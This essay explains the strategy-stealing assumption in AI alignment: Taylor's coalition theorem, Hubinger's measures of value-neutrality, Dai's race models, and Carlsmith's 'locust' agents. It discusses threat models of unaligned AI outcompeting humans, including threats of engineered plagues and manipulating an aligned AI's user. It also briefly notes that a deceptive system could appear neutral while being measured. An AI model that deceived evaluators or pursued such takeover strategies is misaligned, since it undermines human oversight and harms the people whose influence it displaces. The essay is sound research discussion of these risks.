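# The strategy-stealing assumption: a test of whether aligned AI keeps humans competitive, or a vision of the good future?

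## What the strategy-stealing assumption says

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about how humans would fare in a long competition with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not share their aims. Paul Christiano (2019) set it out in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, published on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to keep advanced AI from working against people. Other researchers took up the phrase, and they disagree about whether it names a property that AI systems ought to have or a picture of how the future ought to go.

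Christiano's essay opens with a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano wrote that one might hope at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up going to things that humans like, "in expectation", meaning on average over all the ways the future could turn out. By this measure, a guaranteed 99% for humans counts the same as a 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing. The case moves from the world's resources to the universe's because Christiano has the very long run in mind, when people or machines could be using far more than the Earth.

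Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the reasoning that links the starting fraction to the final one. She had studied coalitions in unit-sum games, where payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is another's loss. If the humans split into 99 groups, each equal to the unaligned AI in size and in skill at acquiring influence, there are a hundred equal players. By symmetry, each should end up with about the same amount, so the humans together should end up with about 99% of the total.

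The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence. "Similarly sized" refers to how much the group controls, not how many people are in it. If the assumption holds, people who control 1% of the world can gain about as much influence over the future as an AI that controls 1%. These people have AI systems of their own, and the assumption is mainly about what those systems can do for them.

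### Aligned AI, resources and flexible influence

Christiano had defined "aligned" a year earlier, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the boss wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, or miss a side effect that the boss would have hated, and still be aligned, because the word describes the assistant's motive, not knowledge or skill. If the assistant buys apples because they think the boss likes them, but the boss prefers oranges, Christiano still counts that as aligned behaviour. An aligned assistant would also try to find out about the oranges, after weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be.

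Christiano admits that the definition is loose. It is unclear what it means for a machine to have a motive, and one cannot simply infer the motive from the training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise their number of descendants. "What the person wants" is even harder to define.

The definition is loose, but it has two consequences for the 99% case. First, alignment is relative to whoever the system works for, so an AI that faithfully serves a miser is as aligned as one that faithfully serves a nurse. Second, an aligned system is not necessarily good at competing. It could be wholly devoted to its user and still lose to a rival that plans further ahead or takes risks the user would never accept. Researchers use *competitiveness* to mean an aligned system's ability to gain resources and influence as well as an unaligned one would,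 and the strategy-stealing assumption adds competitiveness to alignment.

An unaligned AI pursues something that the people around it do not want. The standard example is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. The example is deliberately silly, so that readers can think about a capable system with a fixed aim without wondering whether the aim might have merit.

"Resources" include land, minerals, power stations and computers, but also control of a strategic location, a technology that takes ten years to develop, or a reputation that makes others willing to deal. A *resource share* is the fraction of all these resources that a person or group controls. A *share-holder* is a person or group that holds such a share in a future where aligned AI lets people keep theirs. The share may include company stock but doesn't have to. Nobody has a method for combining things as different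 as a reputation and a copper mine into a percentage, so the 1% and the 99% are figures in a thought experiment, not measurements.

The remaining term is "flexible influence", meaning power and resources whose use people can decide later. Christiano needs the word "flexible" because humans, unlike the paperclip machine, do not yet know what they want over centuries or millions of years. The machine has a settled aim and can turn every mine and factory towards it as soon as that is useful. Humans would first have to work out what they want, individually and together, which writers on the subject call *deliberation* and which could take a very long time. If they had to commit their resources now, they would be relying on a guess. They could instead keep a stock of energy and computers, which, unlike paperclips, they could put to many uses after deliberating.

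The assumption therefore links a plan that serves one fixed aim to a plan that leaves the aim open. An AI that wanted to make paperclips and planned ahead would first acquire energy, computing power, allies and protection from attack. A group of people who had not yet decided between hospitals and space telescopes would want the same things. The two plans diverge only when the AI starts using its resources to make paperclips.

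In the discussion beneath the essay, Christiano imagined a user asking an AI to do something like make money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits or, better still, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". This is broader than telling the AI to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. A fortune that the AI manages and the user can no longer direct would not count as the user's influence.

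### Where the name comes from

The name comes from game theory, and it misleads people without that background. In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, one trying to link the top to the bottom and the other the left side to the right. The game cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, explain why this must be the first player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that same strategy. An extra stone never hurts, so the first player would win too, but both cannot win. They trace the observation, through the columnist Martin Gardner, to the mathematician John Nash. According to Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, it was the first of what is now a broad family of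 strategy-stealing proofs. They also stress that, oddly, it proves the first player can win without showing how.

Christiano borrows the symmetry idea that when two sides have the same options, neither can have a winning method the other lacks. An aligned AI has to be able to find equally good moves for its own side, but it need not spy on an unaligned AI or copy its moves. The comparison with Hex is loose, because the rules of Hex guarantee that the players have matching options, while no rule guarantees this for humans and an unaligned AI. Christiano's essay describes several ways the match could fail. Humans would also have to find the winning strategy and carry it out, whereas Nash's argument shows only that one exists.

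### A test, a forecast and an ideal

People who talk about humans keeping their 99% may be using the number in any of three ways, and they often switch between them without noticing.

The strategy-stealing assumption can serve as a *test* of AI systems. Suppose an aligned system and an unaligned system have equal resources. The aligned system passes if the person using it keeps pace. If that person's share shrinks because the system is slower, or worse at spotting which technologies will matter, the system has failed and somebody should build a better one. The result doesn't depend on whether the person deserved the share or would use it sensibly.

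One can also use the assumption as a *forecast* of who will hold influence. Christiano was already thinking along these lines well before 2019. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) remarked that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had only a small or unpredictable effect on today's world. He saw a good chance that AI would change this, so that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives could have very long-lasting consequences. He added that he was making no claim about what ought to happen.

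The test leaves out much of what a forecast depends on, including who starts with what, whether people actually use the aligned systems available to them, and how much they spend. The economist Philip Trammell, applying Thomas Piketty's model of inequality to a future in which AI drives growth, expects wealth to go to those who save most and invest for the highest long-run return. Savers' share of wealth would then grow relative to spenders', even though no AI system had failed anyone. The 99% in Christiano's example is humanity's combined share, so humans could keep all of it while a few families came to hold nearly all of it.

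One can also treat the number as an *ideal*, an account of what a good future is. On this view, the future goes well when people have influence over it in proportion to their shares, and that division is itself the goal. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, drew a related distinction in the comments on Christiano's essay. Dai separated the narrow claim that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence from a stronger claim, which adds that the universe and human values are such that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome. Dai thought that people, Dai included, were switching back and forth between the two. Even the stronger claim doesn't imply the ideal, since a person might expect a future divided by shares to turn out tolerably well and still deny that the division is what makes it good.

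A pension shows how the three can differ. Suppose a woman of forty has $100,000 in a fund that aims to match the stock market, and all the world's shares are worth $100 trillion, so she owns a billionth of the market. Over the next twenty years the market doubles, and the fund doubles with it. The fund has passed its test because a dollar left in it did as well as the average dollar invested elsewhere in the market.

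Even so, a forecast that she would still own a billionth of the market at sixty may be wrong. Her town has no school, so for several years she drew on the fund to pay for tutors, and her account now holds $150,000 instead of $200,000, which is three quarters of a billionth of the market. Her share fell because of what she needed and spent, through no fault of the fund.

The town still has no school. Even if she had never touched the money and her share had held steady, there would still be no school, because a building and its teachers cost, say, $20 million and she has never had a hundredth of that. If she thinks a good life includes living among children who can read, her ideal is unmet, and the kind of improvement in the fund's returns that the test measures would do little to change that. Conversely, the fund might have lagged the market by a point a year while the town raised a tax and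 built the school, and she might reasonably think herself better off.

Much therefore depends on whether Christiano and the researchers around him intended the assumption as a test of competitiveness or as a vision of a good future. If the town has no school, a fund manager who promised to match the market has still kept that promise, but one who promised the whole town a good life has not. It also matters whether shareholders could, and would, use their shares to build democratic and collective institutions. Four hundred savers who each put in $50,000 could pay for the school and run it together. Holders of shares in the long-run future might likewise commit part of what they own to institutions they govern in common, an arrangement called *pooling* here.

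## How the test works and where it fails

Christiano's argument that a group with 99% of the world's resources can get 99% of the long-run future relies on Jessica Taylor's theorem about coalitions. The proof is short, and it shows less than people who quote the 99% figure tend to assume.

### Taylor's game

In Taylor's setting, n players act at the same time, each choosing from the same set of actions. The rules then divide one unit of "shares" among them, and no player's share can be negative. Player i receives s_i(X, A₁, …, Aₙ), where A₁ to Aₙ are the players' actions and X is a fact about the world that they don't know when they choose, such as which of two energy technologies will turn out cheaper. The game is *symmetric* if the division doesn't depend on who took which action, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

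A *coalition* is a set of players who plan together. Its members may act at random, so Taylor describes their plan as a policy, which gives the probability of each joint action they might take. She then works out how many shares the coalition can expect on average.

Her first result is that a coalition with less than half of the players can be left with almost nothing. Suppose every player names a number from one to a thousand. The most popular number wins, with ties going to the lower number, and the players who named it split the unit evenly. Any coalition with more than half of the players can draw a number at random and have all its members name it, so that number always wins. An outsider has one chance in a thousand of having named the same number. With 100 players and a coalition of 51, the 49 outsiders are nearly half of the players, but their combined expected share is less than a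 thousandth of the total. A longer list of numbers could bring that share arbitrarily close to zero.

No strategy protects a minority in every symmetric game, so a group with 1% of the seats cannot count on keeping 1% of the total. This applies to people as well as machines. Humanity's 99% might be safe as a whole while one person, or even a whole country, has no protection if the rest combine against them.

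Taylor proved a more useful result for majorities. If a coalition has at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows the other players' policies, it has a policy that wins at least (k−1)/k of the shares on average, whatever X turns out to be. For example, half the players can secure half the shares on average, and 99 players in 100 can secure 99%.

In the proof, the humans split into groups that each copy the AI's policy. Suppose there are 100 players, one of them an unaligned AI that bets on fusion power with probability 0.7 and on solar with probability 0.3. The humans act as 99 separate groups of one, and each group chooses independently with the same probabilities. Since the rules ignore identities, all 100 players must have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the AI expects 1% and the humans together expect 99%. The humans don't need a good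 guess about X, because if fusion turns out not to work, the AI is as likely to have bet on it as any human group. If the AI's side consists of several players who coordinate, each human group must be equally large and must copy the coordination too.

Taylor also considered spying. A small coalition can probably eavesdrop on a large one more easily than the reverse, and 99 players would struggle to keep a common plan secret. In her construction, though, each human group has to keep secrets among only as many players as the other side has.

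Outside the game, the majority would have more trouble learning the AI's policy and acting on it. How anyone gains resources depends on where they are and what they already hold, so a move like "buy the land next to my power station" is no use to a group without a power station. Taylor suggested thinking of an action as a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but admitted that it is not obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour.

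Readers of Christiano's essay pressed the point about knowledge. One imagined a duel in which the slower cowboy plans to copy the faster one, and learns only as he falls that the strategy was to shoot first. Christiano's aligned AI would not be copying, because it "uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI originally used to find that strategy". That answers the worry about being one move behind, but the reader's real concern was an AI that hides until it can wipe everyone out in a single strike. An aligned AI could work out the same attack but have no target, because its users don't know they have an enemy. The test has found a shortcoming in the aligned AI only if a better aligned system would have detected the attacker in time. Otherwise, only the forecast that humans stay competitive is wrong.

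### A majority that loses

Another reader first took Taylor's theorem to mean that a majority can always at least break even in a symmetric zero-sum game, where gains and losses cancel, but soon withdrew the claim. A counterexample needs only five people and two colours.

Five players each pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the people in the smaller group split the money. If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays. Three of the players form a coalition against the other two, who agree that one will pick red and the other blue.

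| The three pick | Result for the three | Result for the two |
|---|---|---|
| All blue | −$3.00 | +$3.00 |
| Two blue, one red | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| One blue, two red | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| All red | −$3.00 | +$3.00 |

The three lose whatever they do, even if they see the other side's picks before making their own. Two of them can imitate the opposing pair by picking one red and one blue, and each pair then gains fifty cents. But the third player must also pick a colour, and either choice puts that player in the larger group and loses them a dollar.

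Adding a dollar to everyone's result and dividing by five turns this into one of Taylor's unit-sum games. The three players, who hold 60% of the seats, then get exactly 50% of the total. That is all her theorem guarantees them, since 60% is between a half and two thirds.

The leftover player hardly matters in the case that interested Christiano, because a 99-to-1 split divides evenly. If the AI held 1.5%, the humans could form 65 groups of its size with 1% left over, and their guaranteed share would fall from 98.5% to 65/66, or about 98.48%. The shortfall becomes serious only when the other side is large, such as a rival with 40%.

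### What one AI system has to do

Taylor assumes that every player has the same options. In a contest between people and an unaligned AI, nothing guarantees this, because a group of people can use an option only if their own AI system can find it and carry it out for them, whatever their goals. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger turns this into a condition on a single system in two posts.

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), Hubinger starts from some division of resources among different goals and gives every goal the same system for finding and executing plans. The system is *value-neutral* if the division stays roughly as it was, but not if goals that are easy to specify gain a larger share. To measure this, he proposes calculating how much better things go by each goal's standard when the system works for that goal than when it does nothing, then taking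 the standard deviation of these gains. A perfectly neutral system has a standard deviation of zero.

A reader pointed out that some goals barely respond to effort. A capable AI can greatly help a person who wants paperclips but can do nothing for one who wants perpetual motion machines, so even a fair system would show a large spread. Hubinger's later definition, in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), handles this better because it scores each goal against the range of outcomes possible for that goal.

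It works as follows. Rank everything a system could do by how well it serves some goal U, and imagine choosing at random from the top fraction q of the list. (Hubinger gives simple courses of action more weight in the ranking than complicated ones.) Find the smallest q at which the random choice does at least as well as the real system. The system's *optimisation power* for that goal, written opt_U, is −log₂ q. A system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits, and every extra bit cuts the fraction in half. A training procedure that produces a system train(U) for each goal U is compatible with strategy-stealing, over a set of goals Y, if

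stdev{opt_U(train(U)) : U ∈ Y}

is small. Y should contain the goals that people might actually want an AI to pursue.

A procedure would fail the test if, to use invented figures, it yielded 20 bits when the goal was a company's revenue (about as good as the best one in a million) but only 5 bits when the goal was the well-being of the town around the company's factory (about the best one in 32). Both systems may be trying as hard as they can, but the revenue system is far better at its job.

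Hubinger's example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Suppose an AI tries to do whatever Pichai tells it. He wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a generally good state. If the AI is much better at making money than at the rest, Pichai might give it a great deal of power for that purpose without noticing that his other aims will lose out in the long run. Or he might notice and do it anyway, because Google's competitors use similar systems. This AI is aligned by Christiano's definition, but it still fails the test. The test also correctly identifies the AI as the source of the problem, since one equally good at all of Pichai's aims would have avoided it.

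The definition compares a training procedure only with itself, so a procedure that produced uniformly weak systems would have almost no spread and would pass, even though people who relied on those systems would lose to anyone with a stronger one. To keep its users competitive, an AI must pursue any goal they might give it about as well as it pursues the easiest ones, and must also be about as good as its rivals at the easy ones. In a discussion beneath the earlier post, Hubinger acknowledged having moved between two questions: whether your AI can match the other agents in the world, and whether a single AI, copied many times and put to work for many values, would favour some of them. He expects both to have the same answer, because people will mostly copy an existing advanced system instead of designing a new one. If he is wrong about the copying, a small spread is weaker evidence of competitiveness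 than it looks.

One reader asked why people couldn't tell an AI to hold back on the aims it understands until it has worked out the rest. Part of the answer is that, as in the Pichai case, a firm that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. The same reader doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an AI's planning machinery from its goals, and nobody in the exchange showed how to do it. Another reader pointed out that a deceptive system could behave neutrally while researchers measured it. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the system, not to its outputs, but he agreed that a system that plans ahead might still appear neutral.

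Wei Dai had a different worry about the same kind of system, that the human user might be the bottleneck. An AI that respects its user's wishes may end up relying on the user's sense of what is worth having. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman machine, where you can see that it is taking better squares but can't stop it without handing every move to a machine of your own. Christiano answered that the AI people deploy would judge resources using everything that unaligned AIs know about their usefulness. If the user expected the resources others were gathering to prove more useful, the AI would do better, by the user's own standards, to gather the same things. Such a system would pass the test, but whether anyone can build one that plans so far beyond its user and stays under the user's control is a separate question. Dai thought the two requirements were in tension.

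### Christiano's eleven failures, by cause

Even a perfect AI would not make the world into one of Taylor's games, but Christiano argued that the resemblance is close. He reasoned that what is possible in the very long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can affect now, and that settling space a few decades earlier would hardly matter over billions of years. So unless they cause extinction, people today mostly affect whose preferences will count and by how much, and the total they are competing over is roughly constant. Most ways of gathering resources also look easy to match, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account".

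He called this a plausible default, not a proof, and listed eleven ways it could fail. One commenter sorted nine of them by cause in *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*.

Some of the failures arise because influence is easier to win for some goals than for others. Christiano's top worry was AI alignment itself. If every sufficiently smart AI turned out to want paperclips, building one would help only people who also wanted paperclips. Human organisations could introduce a similar bias. If large groups of people work far better when they pursue numbers that are easy to check, society will drift towards goals that resemble those numbers. It may also be easier to convert people to a simple creed, such as Christiano's example "maximize the complexity of the universe", than to a subtle one, and supporters of a simple aim may find it easier to act together.

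Only the alignment problem on this list is squarely a fault in an AI system, so it counts against the test. The rest are mainly reasons to doubt the forecast. AI engineers cannot do much about slogans spreading faster than qualifications, although an AI would deserve credit for protecting its user from manipulation better than its competitors do.

Other failures arise because people want things besides influence, such as staying alive. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't make quite the same threat in return, although Christiano notes that machines depend on complex infrastructure, which may be as easy to attack as an ecosystem. If an aligned AI takes its orders from a particular person, an enemy can change that person's mind instead of killing them. The person could defend themselves by talking to others only under tightly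 controlled conditions, but most people would rather accept the risk. If their AI offers them a sealed bunker and accurately explains its advantages, and they lose ground because they turn it down, only the forecast has failed.

The last group of causes lies in the game itself, where the total payoff may not be fixed. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority's size doesn't help it match this threat. In Taylor's game, a side 99 times as large can make 99 copies of whatever the small side does, but 99 more doomsday devices would make the threat no more frightening. If the threat works, the minority's share grows fiftyfold, even though neither side's AI has made a mistake. Reckless groups have a milder version of the same advantage, since they can use productive technologies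 that more cautious groups would reject because they carry some risk of extinction. Small groups also gain when larger ones provide protections that everyone needs.

The commenter left out the slow change of values from one generation to the next, which Christiano thought was the most obvious way strategy-stealing had failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the future, for example, would have almost no way to act on them today. Christiano worried about this less than about other kinds of drift, partly because he was inclined to trust descendants and partly because he saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing control to the next generation optional. For anyone who regrets the change in values, it is a reason to doubt the forecast.

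### When the total is not fixed

Among critics of the assumption, Dai has focused most on the fixed total, arguing that technological races in particular obviously lack one. Dai illustrates this with a game in which two players, A and B, are in a race that at most one of them can win. If A wins, A gets 3 and B gets 0. If B wins, B gets 3 but A still gets 2, because A would much rather see a rival win than see everything ruined. If both lose, both get 0, which means B is indifferent between A winning and everything being ruined.

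A goes first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same choices, except that pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

We can solve the game by starting from the end. If the button reaches B, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2 for certain, so A surrenders.

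Neither player presses the button or runs a risk, and no other result would have been better for both. Yet the player who minded ruin more has given up the whole prize to an opponent with the same button and the same odds. Taylor's symmetry no longer holds because the payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Even if A's AI adviser were as good as any in the world, its best advice would still be to surrender, so the game is evidence against the forecast, not against any system's competitiveness.

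The button game shows a cautious side losing its position. Dai used a second model to show both sides keeping their relative positions and wasting much of what they were competing for. Two players each own half of a galaxy, and there is a second galaxy that nobody owns yet. Each player can burn part of their holding to send ships there. If A burns an amount c_A and B burns c_B, A ends with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B),

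which is what is left of A's half plus A's portion of the new galaxy. B's result has the same form. Raising c_A slightly costs A one unit for each unit burnt and gains c_B / (c_A + c_B)². Neither player wants to change course when this gain is exactly 1. If both burn the same amount c, the gain is 1/(4c), so c = 0.25. Each player burns half of what they had, receives half of the second galaxy, and ends with 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If neither had raced and they had split the new galaxy evenly, each would have ended with 1.

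One player's good intentions don't help. If A stays at home while B burns 0.25, A ends with 0.5 and B takes the entire new galaxy. If B burns nothing, A can burn almost nothing and take the whole galaxy. The players could agree in advance not to race, but each would need some assurance that the other would comply.

Both sides finish the race with half of whatever is left, so the assumption holds for relative shares, and an AI that kept its owner level with the other side has passed the test. But in this model the race burns a quarter of all the resources, which undermines the hope in Christiano's opening example that 99% of *the universe's resources* would go to things humans like.

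Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who often uses the assumption, disagrees with Dai about how far any of this applies. He thinks that if people solved alignment more or less completely, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares chiefly about the long run, because they want long-run resources and the supply is close to fixed. He allows a few exceptions, and grants that matching an unaligned rival might require aggressive or unpleasant defensive steps, such as moving into a bunker. He guesses that the race would waste only a small fraction of the available resources, since a tiny amount of energy would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed.

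The speed of light gives this some support, because it limits how much time a player can save by using more energy to go faster. Over a billion light years, going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes more than three times the energy and saves about nine million years. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes more than three times the energy again and saves less than one million. Each further step takes more energy and saves about a tenth as much time. Dai conceded the point about speed but replied that a player could use the energy to send more ships, including warships, which is the situation the galaxy model describes.

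Dai and Greenblatt disagree about how much of a new galaxy extra spending wins. In Dai's formula, doubling your spending wins you more of the galaxy, however much you already spend. If Greenblatt is right, a tiny amount of spending wins nearly all that anyone can win, so both sides stop there and each ends with very nearly 1. The physics is still unsettled. Greenblatt said that he hadn't looked into it seriously and could be totally wrong, and Dai offered the model to convey an intuition.

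Greenblatt's reply is weaker against the button game. He expects powerful agents to find such negotiation easy, given the values he thinks they are likely to have. Dai answered that negotiation is easy in the button game too, and that the cautious player loses anyway, because the mere possibility of a destructive war gives an advantage to whichever side minds it less. Another participant defended the idea as useful, since many real situations come close to having a fixed total and it helps to say exactly where they depart from it. By that person's count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures depend on the total.

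### Locusts

Races like the one in Dai's galaxy model are wasteful, and everyone in them would prefer not to race. In a talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) called such cases *negative-sum dynamics*, meaning competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Arms races are a familiar example. Coordination is a known remedy, though a difficult one, and no one wants it to fail. Carlsmith thought that people too often confuse these dynamics with something worse, a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. As he uses the phrase, this is a case in which good values lose even though competition isn't wasting anything that both sides would like to save.

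His example starts with a contest that goes well, between a person who wants to fill the universe with happiness and a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Each can copy whatever the other does until the very end. If a race between them threatened to burn up the galaxies, they could agree to call it off, because the machine wants those galaxies for paperclips.

The machine could instead be what Carlsmith calls a locust, an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further purpose for them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted the galaxy for anything else, even paperclips, would find that crazy. The locust gives up nothing it values, so it has no reason to accept a truce. Nor can anyone bargain it out of an arms race, because it likes building weapons.

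Carlsmith thinks locusts may well make the assumption false, and that coordination won't fix this. By Christiano's wording he is right, because anyone who copies the locust's method has no flexible influence left afterwards. But the AI isn't at fault. A person's aligned AI could work out the locust's whole plan, and the person would reject it because it destroys what they were competing for. In a universe with locusts, a perfectly competitive AI passes the test even though its owner may end up with very little.

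Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages of good values. Decent agents may refuse to lie, steal, or use strategies that involve great suffering. They may have frail humans to protect, and they may move more slowly than agents that never stop to reflect. The usual remedy is to constrain the competition, by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by limiting how fast anyone may expand or arm. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because it would take so much control and could go so badly wrong. But he concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of constraint, at least against locusts.

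In the question session recorded in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, an audience member said that the assumption seemed obviously crazy, since an agent that wanted something bizarre enough would behave like nobody else. Carlsmith agreed that it would be very false as a claim about every possible set of values, and said it makes more sense to start with your own values and look for particular disadvantages. He also admitted that the locust is a slightly unfair opponent, because he had been free to search all possible values for one that would win, and real competition may never produce it. Another questioner noted that no locusts exist now and that the first ones would probably be only half-locusts. Carlsmith thought the same pressure would still apply, because an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake gains a small advantage over those that don't.

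The main reply from people who worry less is that space favours the defender. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80%, and estimated that letting locusts compete unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first could devote a small fraction of their resources to defence and hold out against anyone not prepared to commit far more. The same commenter noted that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets. Carlsmith said he was struck by how confidently people told him that space warfare favours defence.

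Defence protects what you already hold, though, and a locust's advantage is greatest in the race to galaxies that nobody has reached. The speed of light is a better safeguard there. If everyone's probes already travel at 99.9% of it, no amount of burning will make a locust's probes 1% faster. Locusts might still gain by spending less time at each stop before launching again, and even a small lead could compound over many stops.

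Neither safeguard would help against vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Greenblatt counts it among his exceptions to the fixed total. The commenter who put defence at 80% thought there was roughly a 40% chance that agents in our universe could trigger it. If they can, an agent with a tiny share could ruin everyone else's unless someone was keeping watch everywhere.

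## Whether the authors offered a test or an ideal

Taylor's theorem applies whether a coalition would spend its shares on hospitals or on paperclips, so it contains no account of a good future. If the strategy-stealing assumption does contain one, it came from Christiano. Critics and defenders can both quote him in support, drawing on the 2019 essay, the discussion beneath it, and a later essay on keeping human deliberation separate from competition.

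### Lowered goalposts

Near the end of the 2019 essay, Christiano said he wanted the assumption because it let him formalise some "lowered goalposts" for AI alignment, under which researchers "just want to ensure that AI is compatible with strategy-stealing". He said these easier goalposts were an important part of why he thought researchers could solve the problem at all.

The higher standard would be an AI that works out what a good future is and brings it about. Christiano had argued earlier, in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, that people could manage with less. He considered machines that learn what people want and then help them get it. An ambitious learner would try to discover everything a person ultimately values, while a narrow one would learn specific preferences, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday and not wanting to inconvenience anyone. He defended the narrow kind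 by pointing out that some goals are useful to people whatever else they want, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources, and understanding the world and themselves better. A machine could learn these goals reliably and pursue them with all its ingenuity without knowing what people would eventually use the resources for.

By the time of the strategy-stealing essay, he thought an agent trained only by narrow learning would probably not be aligned and competitive enough for the argument to apply, and he saw the technique as one step in building something stronger. But he kept the aim of gathering influence first and deciding what to use it for later. He wrote that a natural way for an AI to give its user what they want is to get into a good position to influence the world "and then ask the user later".

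Christiano also had a practical reason to care about competitiveness. He treated unaligned AI as a benchmark that alignment researchers have to compete with. The further aligned systems fall short of it, the more pressure everyone feels to give up on alignment and accept the risk. A shipping company might prefer a safe system and still drop it if a rival's unsafe one halves the cost of every delivery. This is a good reason to want competitive aligned systems, even for someone with no opinion about how to divide the galaxies.

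Christiano's other limits on the project support the same reading. He wanted a term for the alignment problem that distinguished it from "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". One guide to his research programme lists preventing nuclear war among the abilities the programme did not aim to give AI assistants. Christiano also had a limited period in mind. Dai once worried that an unaligned AI might use up materials that humans would later turn out to need, and that aligned AI would copy it before anyone knew better. He set the worry aside because Christiano had called his approach an interim solution, meant to preserve people's influence for perhaps the next thousand years, before they had access to most of the universe's resources.

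This evidence makes it close to certain that the assumption was meant as a test, the first of the three readings. Christiano stated that purpose, and Hubinger, who built a measure on the idea, described it as a property that a single AI may or may not have.

### The hope at the start

Christiano's opening paragraph gives some reason to suspect that he wanted more than a test. In it he expressed a hope about how the universe's resources end up being used, which concerns outcomes rather than any AI system.

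His argument for a roughly constant total also implies that, extinction aside, people today shape the long run mostly by changing the relative weight of different preferences. He expected groups with different preferences to approach *efficient* outcomes over time, meaning those that nobody could change to everyone's benefit. The weights then determine which efficient outcome the groups reach. He added that control of resources is one of the main things that give a preference weight today.

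Many different outcomes can be efficient. Suppose Ann wants to turn a field into an orchard and Ben wants a football pitch. Leaving half the field covered in rubble is inefficient, because both would be happier if they cleared it. Once it is cleared, using the whole field as an orchard is efficient, since any change would leave Ann with fewer trees. Using it all as a pitch is also efficient, and so is any split that wastes no land. If Ann's preferences have nine times the weight of Ben's, he might get only a corner of the field.

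So if our choices mostly change the weights, then anyone who wants a good future should want good weights, and the only weights in Christiano's example are the ones people already have. Critics have a point here, because Christiano didn't say what the right weights would be, though he never said they were the existing ones. In his defence, he was describing how influence works today and comparing humans with a machine that wants paperclips. Only the split between humans and the machine matters in that comparison, so he did not need a view about how humans should divide their share.

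Christiano also didn't think that influence depends only on resources. People gain influence by working with others who share their values, and a rival can match this only if the rival's values are just as common. He concluded that a majority can steal such strategies from a minority but not the other way around. He also imagined a parliament with obscure rules, where a skilled member can favour one set of values through manoeuvres that nobody else can copy. A group might protect itself by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament, but he wasn't sure that even this would restore the symmetry between groups. The resource share is a simplification of a messier idea that includes politics.

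As a forecast, the essay is heavily hedged. Christiano wrote that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it were, while studying the ways it could fail. In one of his cases, an unaligned AI spends its entire 1% of resources on influencing the long-run future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it and the rest on living. The AI then accounts for 1 of the 10.9 points spent on the long-run future, which gives it about 9% of the influence. Christiano rounded this to 10%. He considered it a one-time advantage that would not change the basic dynamics, and he suggested that a majority might recover the lost influence, for example by taxing savers.

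Dai found this too glib. If people would decide after enough thought that they should have cared more about the long run, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe had to offer. Christiano replied that he did worry about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to ruin it. For example, they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought this probably belonged on his list of failures.

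The forum invited readers to estimate the probability that the assumption is, in Christiano's own words, a good enough approximation to act on. The 23 named forecasters gave answers from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four answers were above 50%. The forecasters were volunteers from a small community, so the figures show little more than that Christiano had not persuaded many of his most interested readers.

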